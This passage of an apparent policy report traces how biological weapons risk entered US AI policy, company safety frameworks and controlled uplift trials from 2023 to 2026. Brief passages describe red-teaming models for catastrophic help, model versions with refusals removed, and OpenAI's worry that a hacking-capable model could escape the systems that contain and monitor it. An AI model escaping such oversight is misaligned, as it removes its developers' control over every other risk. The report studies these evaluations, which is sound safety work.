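The order included a subsection on AI and CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend rules for the models involved. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. The subsection required no separate study of the other three kinds of weapon.

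The order clearly put biology first among weapons, but it gave cybersecurity at least as much attention. It had a subsection on protecting critical infrastructure and using AI to find weaknesses in government software. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* noted that DNA synthesis might seem an odd subject for an order on AI, and took its inclusion as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern in AI safety.

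### Screening orders for DNA

The provisions on synthetic DNA were the order's most practical measures on biology. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Most of these companies already screened customers' requests, but only voluntarily, and the industry's main screening consortium represented perhaps 80 per cent of the market, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (2023).

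Biden gave the White House's science office 180 days to write a screening framework that covered both the sequences and the people ordering them. Agencies that funded biological research then had another 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that laboratories buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to test how well the screening worked.

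The order left screening voluntary for suppliers and relied on their wish to keep customers with federal grants. This is a strong incentive because the American government funds so much research. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, expected the order to influence suppliers abroad too. But it put no condition on buyers without federal money, a gap Batalis had also seen in rules of this kind.

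Screening has an advantage over most other measures against AI misuse because its value does not depend on the disputed evidence about chatbots. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer, whether he used a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague's advice to decide what to order. 1a3orn doubts that missing information is the main obstacle, and anyone who shares that doubt has a stronger reason to want control over the materials.

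### Harris in London and the Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London, the day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described dangers ranging from AI-enabled cyberattacks to "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said that people often called these threats existential.

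She then argued that this was too narrow. She suggested that it was existential for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She said governments should deal with "the full spectrum of AI risk", including harms people were already suffering.

Harris disputed how much attention the extreme dangers deserved, but she assumed her audience would recognise biological weapons as one of them and offered no evidence or explanation. A year earlier, she would probably have had to provide both.

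At the summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said that powerful general-purpose models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and where AI might amplify risks such as disinformation.

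The signatories included China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States and its allies, so biology was no longer a concern of American companies and officials alone. But the declaration created no duties, and its wording is vague. It refers to "biotechnology" rather than biological weapons, and it mentions cybersecurity first, as Harris did in her speech.

A statement signed by so many governments also tends to focus on dangers they already agree on. States have long treated disease and hacking as security problems, but they disagree sharply about surveillance, censorship and discrimination. Anthropic had given a similar reason for its own work on national security that July. The declaration is therefore good evidence that biology had become an accepted example of a danger from AI, but much weaker evidence that the 28 governments had compared the risks and found it among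 the worst.

### What happened after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the order's reporting rules, including the special threshold for biological models.

The idea of DNA screening survived better than the rest. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later Trump order again tied research funding to screening. Trump's AI Action Plan of summer 2025 went further on paper than Biden's policy, calling for ways to enforce the screening condition instead of trusting assurances from suppliers and buyers.

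In practice there was little to enforce, because the revised screening policy that Trump had told officials to produce by August 2025 had still not appeared a year later. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also reported that the White House biosecurity team, which might have written the policy, had as many as 30 people under Biden but shrank quickly after the change of president. At times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

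Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. The administration also removed the White House pandemic office's entire staff, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. Most of these details come from former officials who spoke anonymously and disapproved of the cuts. A White House official did not address the newspaper's questions about staffing, but called Biden's screening policy inadequate and said the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing".

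Trump's staff became interested again in testing AI models in spring 2026, because a new generation of models could break into computer networks. Officials who had rejected government oversight of unreleased models began to support it. In May Trump backed away from signing an order on the subject. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had played a key part in lobbying against it.

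Trump signed a version on 2 June. Developers can choose to give government agencies 30 days to examine a powerful new model before its release. The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. *Five Things*, from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), pointed out that the review covered cyber risks but not biology.

This was a large change from 2023, when every major document included both biology and hacking. Hacking was the obvious place for the government to start, because its interest began with what it had seen models do, and nobody had seen a comparable demonstration in biology.

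By August there were signs that biology was returning to the agenda. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risk. It also cited a Politico report of a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. But these were early steps, and the Council on Strategic Risks found that federal biosecurity spending had peaked in 2024 and that the administration had proposed further cuts.

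### Whether the companies needed the government

The companies remained concerned about biology after the Biden administration ended in January 2025, which suggests they had not put it first mainly to satisfy that administration. In July 2025, when the White House had few specialists left, OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss using its systems for biological defence. It also told the administration that its models were approaching the level it considered a serious biological risk. In June 2026 the heads of four leading developers asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory.

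Companies were now trying to interest the White House, which had asked them for ideas in 2023. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, because it was offering officials a version of GPT for biological defence. But developers also restricted their own models' answers about risky biology, which annoyed paying customers. A company that cared only about government contracts would have had little reason to impose such limits. Researchers complained that Anthropic's were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026.

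By 2025, then, the priority no longer depended on government support, though it may have earlier. The commitments and the order came while most developers were still deciding what to test, and they gave companies that had not thought about biology a reason to do so. The government quite possibly helped establish the priority, which the companies could then maintain without help.

The loss of support mattered more for dangers that the leading developers could not control. They could not make DNA suppliers screen their customers, and they could do little about other laboratories' specialised biological models. A survey by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by mattsbiodefense, found that fewer than 1.5 per cent of more than 1,100 such models had any safeguards against misuse. Under Biden's lower threshold, officials would at least have learned about the largest American ones.

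Other chatbot developers did not have to follow the example of OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI said its tests of leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, indicated that the models lacked protections like those in American ones. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the declaration did not require Chinese developers to add such protections.

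## How biological weapons entered the companies' safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test whether their models could help with biological weapons. Over the next five months two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, published rules for acting on the results. These safety frameworks made biological risk a regular consideration in decisions about training and release, but did not at first rank it above cyberattacks.

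### From a test result to a safeguard

Under a safety framework, a company sets a threshold for each dangerous ability, tests its models against it, and promises to add stronger safeguards before continuing with any model that reaches it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary of a later version of the company's rules, calls such promises "if-then" commitments and uses biology relevant to making weapons as its example.

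*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that other dangerous industries often use risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead, because they can test capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate risks. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now, but want companies to define risk thresholds as well and use them to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

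Like the rule that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in May 2023, a capability threshold does not account for how rarely anyone attempts a biological attack. Thresholds for different dangers also have no common unit. An aviation regulator can compare engine failures with fires by their chance of causing a crash, but a company can set one threshold for help with pathogens and another for help with hacking without deciding which danger is greater.

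### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Such a scheme would work for any danger, so its use is little evidence of which one Anthropic feared most. Anthropic also noted that the analogy fails in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built.

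Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, meaning events that a model directly caused, that would not have happened without the model, and that were on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Its example was a model that could provide information about biological weapons that a search engine could not, but too unreliably to be useful.

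Anthropic thought Claude 2 sometimes fitted this description, and cited its red-teaming as part of the evidence. Gryphon's tests supported the point about unreliability but not the comparison with a search engine.

A model could reach ASL-3 in either of two ways:

- Through misuse, if access to the model would substantially increase the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe. The model might do this by giving more people the necessary capabilities, lowering the cost or making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic measured the increase against what people could already do with resources such as search engines and textbooks.
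- Through autonomy, if the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and gather resources with no human trying to stop it.

Anthropic's definition of misuse does not mention biology and would apply equally to a model that helped someone bring down a power grid. Immediately after the definition, however, Anthropic called biological weapons its "first area of effort" and said it was developing tests for them with outside experts. It expected to work on cyberattacks and the other CBRN weapons "in the near future". When it announced the policy, its example of deliberate misuse was terrorists or states using a model to create biological weapons.

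Anthropic also came closer than it had in July to explaining why biology came first. It wrote that it had focused on the sources of catastrophe that it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. Biology easily met the second condition after Gryphon's work. A danger that nobody knew how to test for would have had to wait, however severe it was.

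### What Anthropic could publish

The most detailed tests in the policy were for autonomy. Anthropic gave five sample tasks, such as retraining another company's language model and adding a feature to web software. It wanted tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

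Anthropic published no tasks, scores or pass mark for biology. It said it would not publish its first work in the area for the time being, but would share what was safe and useful with parties such as other developers. It still had to work out which attackers and attacks to worry about, which abilities would help them, and what measurable signs would show that a model had those abilities. It admitted to "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of this work.

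In September 2023, Anthropic said it was putting more effort into biology than into autonomy, but outsiders could roughly check whether a model had reached the autonomy threshold by testing it on the five tasks. For biology, they had to rely on the company's account, as they had with Gryphon's results.

Every ASL-3 model required the same safeguards, whichever kind of misuse had put it at that level. Before training one, Anthropic would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and that even a state could not do so without significant expense. Before releasing one, it would have leading specialists spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying to get catastrophic help from the model, and would release it only if they failed. The subjects had to include the most extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity, so a model that was safe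 on biology but dangerous on hacking could not pass.

Anthropic also suggested taking people with roughly a real attacker's skills, giving only some of them the model, and comparing how well the two groups did. This was the experiment critics of the early papers wanted.

To avoid training a dangerous model by accident, Anthropic promised to run its tests each time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, and every three months in any case. It would set the tests to trigger somewhat below the capability level that worried it. If a model triggered them before the security measures were ready, the company would pause training.

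### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. It would rate each one low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing one only if none was critical. The four categories were formally equal, because too high a rating in any of them could stop a release.

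CBRN came second on the list, but the order seems to have meant little. While OpenAI was still drafting the framework, Madry, one of its researchers, put persuasion first and CBRN third in a statement published by Senator Schumer's office. OpenAI's update for the Bletchley summit put cybersecurity first and persuasion third.

OpenAI described the levels of CBRN risk as follows:

- Low: the model is about as useful to someone making a weapon as textbooks and search engines are.
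- Medium: it gives meaningfully better help to people who are already experts and want to create a known threat.
- High: it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or it gives meaningfully better help that lets anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a CBRN threat.
- Critical: it enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, lets anyone at all create a known one, or can do all the engineering work itself through connected equipment.

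This scale covers both fears that Sandbrink had separated that summer, about novices and about experts. OpenAI also now gave tacit knowledge, which the GPT-4 system card had left out, as an example of what a medium-risk model might provide. It was thus planning for a model that could convey the kind of knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says written advice cannot.

The wording applies to all four kinds of weapon. But when OpenAI explained the high level, it wrote that making such weapons accessible to people with basic training would require drastic action, "especially for biological and chemical risks", because the materials are easier to obtain.

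### Whether biology had a lower bar

The definitions of "high" suggest an unstated ranking of the risks, because a model could reach that level in CBRN by assisting a person but in cybersecurity only by doing the work itself. In CBRN, it was enough for the model to give meaningful help to a student. In cybersecurity, the model had to find and develop valuable attacks on well-protected systems without human intervention, or carry out a whole operation by itself from a detailed plan.

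In this sense OpenAI did set a lower bar for biology, probably because it thought the worst outcome would be much worse. Its explanation of the critical level mentions millions of deaths. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows whether it is harder for a model to hack a protected system unaided or to turn a student into a competent weapon-maker. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about how little instructions achieve, the bar for CBRN was very high.

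The sample tests suggest the opposite. OpenAI's illustrative scorecard included nine sample tests or measures for persuasion, five for autonomy, four for cybersecurity and three for CBRN. The document also described two imaginary cases in which a model reached a dangerous level, one about persuasion and the other about hacking.

All three CBRN tests were mainly about biology, however. In two of them, people would write instructions for developing a biological agent, some using GPT and a search engine and others using only a search engine. One of these tests would use biologists with doctorates, and the other would use undergraduates. The third test concerned suppliers of DNA. OpenAI noted that the first two should also be run with specialists and students in the other CBRN fields, but it wrote them for biology.

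These two tests included a comparison group with only internet access, so they could in principle measure uplift. But OpenAI had put the letter X where the results would go, and it described all its thresholds as speculative. At the end of 2023, biology was more prominent than the other weapons in OpenAI's framework, but CBRN as a whole was not more prominent than the other risk categories.

### How persuasion left the list

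The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, moved biological and chemical capabilities to the top of its list of tracked categories, followed by cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion from the list.

OpenAI now had five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk had to be plausible, meaning that the company could identify a path from the model to severe harm, and it had to be measurable with tests. The harm had to be severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

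These criteria came partly from a competitor. In a footnote, OpenAI said that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which was then new, had informed them.

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and it said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and criteria for inclusion. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

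The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* disputed OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion from the framework. It described the inclusion of persuasion as one of the best things about the first version, because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and objected that OpenAI had not kept it even as a subject for research. It also argued that OpenAI was still responsible for addressing persuasion, even if society had to respond as well. When the critic put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models, o3 recommended reinstating persuasion at least as a research category.

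The objection is fair, mainly because in 2023 OpenAI had described critical persuasion as the ability to get almost anyone to act against their own interests, and called it a powerful weapon for controlling countries. A model that could do that would seem capable of severe harm. OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion failed. It was most likely the last, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it. A definition of harm based on deaths and financial losses also does not obviously cover a manipulated election.

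When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it worried most about influence operations. By 2025, it had removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could stop a release and put biology first on that list.

OpenAI's five criteria suit biology well. Developers had been building tests for it since 2023, and an epidemic is fast and hard to reverse. Biology fits the "net new" criterion least well, because 1a3orn and Batalis had both argued that much of what a chatbot could teach was already available. OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one for biology, so readers cannot see how it would apply each one.

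### Biology ahead of the other weapons

The 2025 version also split up the CBRN category, moving nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of research categories that OpenAI would study but not yet use to decide on releases. OpenAI said that much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that the materials are very hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside secret government programmes. These reasons suggest that a chatbot would make less difference and that OpenAI could not properly test how much it helped, not that a nuclear weapon would do less damage.

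Chemical weapons stayed in the tracked category, but OpenAI said in another footnote that it would prioritize biological tests because biological threats were potentially more severe. It would treat the results as indicators of both biological and chemical risk. The tests might therefore miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, because it had found that "low" and "medium" played no part in its decisions. The new levels also largely separated help to novices from help to experts, which the 2023 levels had combined. A model now reached the high level in biology and chemistry if it gave novices enough help to create known threats. OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. A model reached the critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new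 threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat through connected equipment.

OpenAI measured the help a novice got against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If a company compared each model only with the one before, every gain might look harmless even when the total was large. Anthropic had guarded against a similar problem in 2023 by leaving other companies' language models out of its baseline. But it said it might lower a model's level if biological defences improved or the dangerous information became more widely available anyway.

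Under a fixed baseline, a company may have to restrict a model that adds nothing to what a rival already offers. OpenAI therefore allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

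OpenAI now gave biology priority in practice too. The second version of its framework uses biological weapons as its one example of how the company tests a tracked capability, whereas the 2023 version had used persuasion and hacking. For the new example, the company's experts had written questions covering the whole process of making a biological weapon, including how to solve problems in the laboratory.

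Biology came first on OpenAI's list, but cybersecurity got stricter treatment. A model that reached the high level in either category needed strong protection against theft, and safeguards against malicious users before its release. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only cybersecurity also triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI explained that a model good at hacking might escape the systems used to contain and monitor it, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk.

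OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had said in August it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. The rewrite came amid concerns about hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its tighter safeguards to a security incident and to signs that a coming model might reach the critical level in cybersecurity.

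### Revisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the version of its policy that took effect on 15 October 2024, a year after the first, Anthropic explicitly required ASL-3 safeguards for abilities such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or doing AI research autonomously. In 2023, Anthropic had put biology first only in the explanation that accompanied the policy. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic kept all four kinds of weapons under one heading.

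Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main parts are now recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, which outside experts may review. Anthropic built the first version around the ASLs, which are now covered in notes in an appendix. Another appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

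Google DeepMind has had a framework since 2024 and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed their definitions to pick out the threats that needed the strictest controls, and said it also applied safeguards before a model reached a threshold. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some fields. With these changes Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, became more selective about which dangers got the most attention.

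The table shows how the categories changed at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2023.

| Framework | Risk categories | Where biology stood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Misuse, such as CBRN and cyber threats; autonomy and replication | First area of testing, but with no published threshold |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research among the triggers for ASL-3 | Named in the rule as part of CBRN |
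| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Formally equal, but the main subject of the CBRN tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025, still in use in October 2026 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Listed first and tested ahead of chemistry |

### From company policy to law

Koessler and colleagues recount that, at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They could define it by what a model could do, by the estimated risk or in other ways. With this promise, companies that had no framework took on the method that Anthropic and OpenAI had used.

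By late 2025 twelve companies had a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54 per cent.

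They found that the frameworks tended to concentrate on dangers chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and that most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. This helps explain why biology has kept its place on these lists, since a company that doesn't search for new threats is unlikely to find one that deserves to replace it. All twelve companies also did badly at stating how much risk they would accept, so readers can't tell from their documents whether biology deserves more attention than cyberattacks.

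Governments have since given the frameworks legal weight. Stelling and colleagues describe how this works in two places:

- In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set standards.
- In California, a 2025 law known as SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own rules, though it is still unclear what would count as breaking them.

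Both laws build on documents the companies had already started writing voluntarily. Under the Californian law in particular, the state can enforce a threshold for biological weapons that a company set for itself. That gives the companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, and vagueness was one of Stelling and colleagues' main complaints.

The laws also affected which dangers a company has to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet such requirements, covers cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list is almost the same as the one OpenAI drew up in December 2023, and in the same order. It again includes nuclear and radiological weapons alongside biological ones, as well as persuasion, now called harmful manipulation.

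OpenAI uses two lists of risks. The list it uses to decide what is too dangerous to release starts with biology and omits persuasion. Its document for regulators gives manipulation its own category and includes biology under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, which are listed after cybersecurity.

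## What controlled trials of AI help with biology found

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first safety frameworks, in September and December 2023, before anyone had published results from a controlled trial of AI help with biology. Both frameworks depended on comparing what people can do with a model to what they can do with search engines and textbooks, and only a controlled trial can make that comparison properly.

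To measure how much a model helps, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task with the internet alone. They should assign people to the groups at random, so that only chance makes one group more skilled at the start, and graders should not know who had a model. With few participants, chance can still put the more skilled people in one group, so a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

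### RAND's planning exercise

RAND, working with Gryphon, ran what seems to have been the first such trial in the summer of 2023. Some teams were still working on 22 September, three days after Anthropic's policy took effect. RAND's preliminary report that October described some worrying answers from chatbots but did not determine whether they went beyond what was already online. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) presented the results in January 2024, about a month after OpenAI's framework came out.

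Twelve teams of three researchers pretended to be malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and wrote plans for a biological attack. In each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND wanted each team to include someone with experience in biology, so the trial did not test complete novices.

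Four biology experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, and four security experts scored them on the same scale for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores into a viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root. An attack needs both the biology and the operations to work, and under this formula a plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology scored 3, where an ordinary average would have given it 5.

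The plans averaged 3.52 with the internet alone and 3.30 with a chatbot. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. No plan in either group reached the range that the experts called satisfactory.

The trial could not rule out a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have required a sample ten times larger. Single teams also strongly affected the averages. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and scored lowest of the four. Excluding that scenario increases the chatbot teams' deficit from 0.22 to 0.56.

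The results of three extra teams, all with chatbots, suggest that the people mattered more than the tools. Two of these teams knew little about biology or language models, and they had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third, whose members were very experienced with language models, had the highest score, though apparently because they read the scientific literature carefully. That score is less reliable than the others because only four experts marked the plan, and it did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

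Both chatbots had their safeguards on. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The trial was therefore a reasonable test of the chatbots available in 2023, but it did not measure well the models' underlying ability, which Gryphon had tried to assess for Anthropic.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results could not rule out a risk. But Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted a blunter conclusion from the January publication, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". He thought this might be an overstatement because RAND had tested only planning.

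### Casagrande's earlier account

In December 2023, a month before RAND published, Casagrande described the same trial differently to Schumer's forum. He said teams with a language model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

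The published figures partly fit this. Teams with LLM A averaged 3.94 for operations, against 3.06 for the internet-only teams, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Teams with LLM B did slightly worse than the internet-only teams.

Casagrande may have been referring to LLM A and using "significantly" in its everyday sense. He may also have relied on the experts' initial scores, which they revised after discussing the plans. The published figures are better evidence, and they don't support a general claim that chatbots improved operational planning.

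Even LLM A's lead may have had little to do with the model's knowledge. In one scenario, its team focused on operations rather than biology and got the lowest biology score of all 15, with a plan the experts found confusing or wrong.

### OpenAI's study of experts and students

On 31 January 2024, six weeks after publishing its framework, OpenAI reported a study similar to the two tests it had outlined there. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet.

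Participants worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, on five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, though perhaps only because language models write longer answers. None of these gains was statistically significant.

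The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, whose refusals slowed them down. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts benefit more than students.

In its controlled trial, OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time. Participants took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each task. Time savings had been the main finding about weapons in the GPT-4 system card. Both results could be right, because the questions used for the system card may have been longer and harder, but the controlled trial deserves more weight.

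The statistical significance of the results is open to some argument. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks for two groups of people, which makes about 50 comparisons. At the usual cut-off, chance alone would make two or three of them look significant, so OpenAI applied a stricter one. It added in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

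OpenAI also argued that standard statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be far worse. That is a good reason to set a lower standard of evidence before a trial starts, but a much weaker reason to read more into the results afterwards. OpenAI called the uplift mild at most and said it did not know how large an improvement would be dangerous.

The study also partly supported the sceptics. OpenAI's staff found more dangerous material online than they had expected, yet biological attacks remained very rare. They concluded that the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access or expertise than information. 1a3orn had made a similar argument the previous autumn.

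### The case against the early studies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the 2024 review by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, covers these trials along with the MIT classroom exercise and a short report in Anthropic's model card for Claude 3. Anthropic mentioned "minor uplift" but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was statistically significant. Gryphon took part in all three studies that included an internet comparison, so they were less independent of one another than they looked.

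Peppin and colleagues objected mainly that the studies covered only access to information and planning. They knew of no study that connected better information from a chatbot with success at the later stages of an attack. They wanted researchers to examine every stage and pay more attention to models built specifically for biology, and they wanted policymakers to start from a precise account of how a model would lead to physical harm.

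They concluded that the popular fears lacked scientific support and that current models posed no immediate risk. A US commission on biotechnology had said much the same about language models in January 2024.

Peppin and colleagues were right that nobody had demonstrated the danger, but their conclusion that there was "no immediate risk" is less well supported. The RAND and OpenAI studies could have detected only large effects, so their results are compatible with chatbots giving moderate help. Peppin and colleagues also wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, but their own table marked the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND had measured a slight decrease.

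Three of the review's authors worked for Cohere and one for Mistral, both of which develop language models. They had a commercial stake in how governments judged the risk, as did the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who ran their own trials.

### Stronger models and written tests

Meanwhile, the models were improving quickly. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) described small controlled trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its latest model. Anthropic employees and outside participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Some of these versions were less likely to refuse than the public one.

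The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

The following month, when OpenAI published the second version of its framework, researchers including staff of SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. A model has to pick out all the correct statements from a list and gets no credit for a partly right answer. The leading model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on the test, even in their own specialities. Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year.

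The test gave good evidence that models contained knowledge that experts have. It could not measure uplift, however, because the experts answered the questions using the internet, without help from a model, and the models were tested separately.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from the virology test and seven other sets of biology tasks, all of which they could do at a computer. Most of the researchers were from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With language models, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.6 to 6.9 times). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with language models also did better than experts who had only the internet.

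This effect is far larger than RAND or OpenAI had found, but it rests on fairly few people. Ten participants without a science background answered all the written questions, sometimes with a model and sometimes without one, and 47 others with scientific training did the programming tasks. All the participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two of the published tests online.

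No trial had shown that models could guide motivated users to develop biological weapons when Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that models could already do so. Their argument relied on examples, which alone cannot show what the same users would have managed without a model.

### Novices in a laboratory

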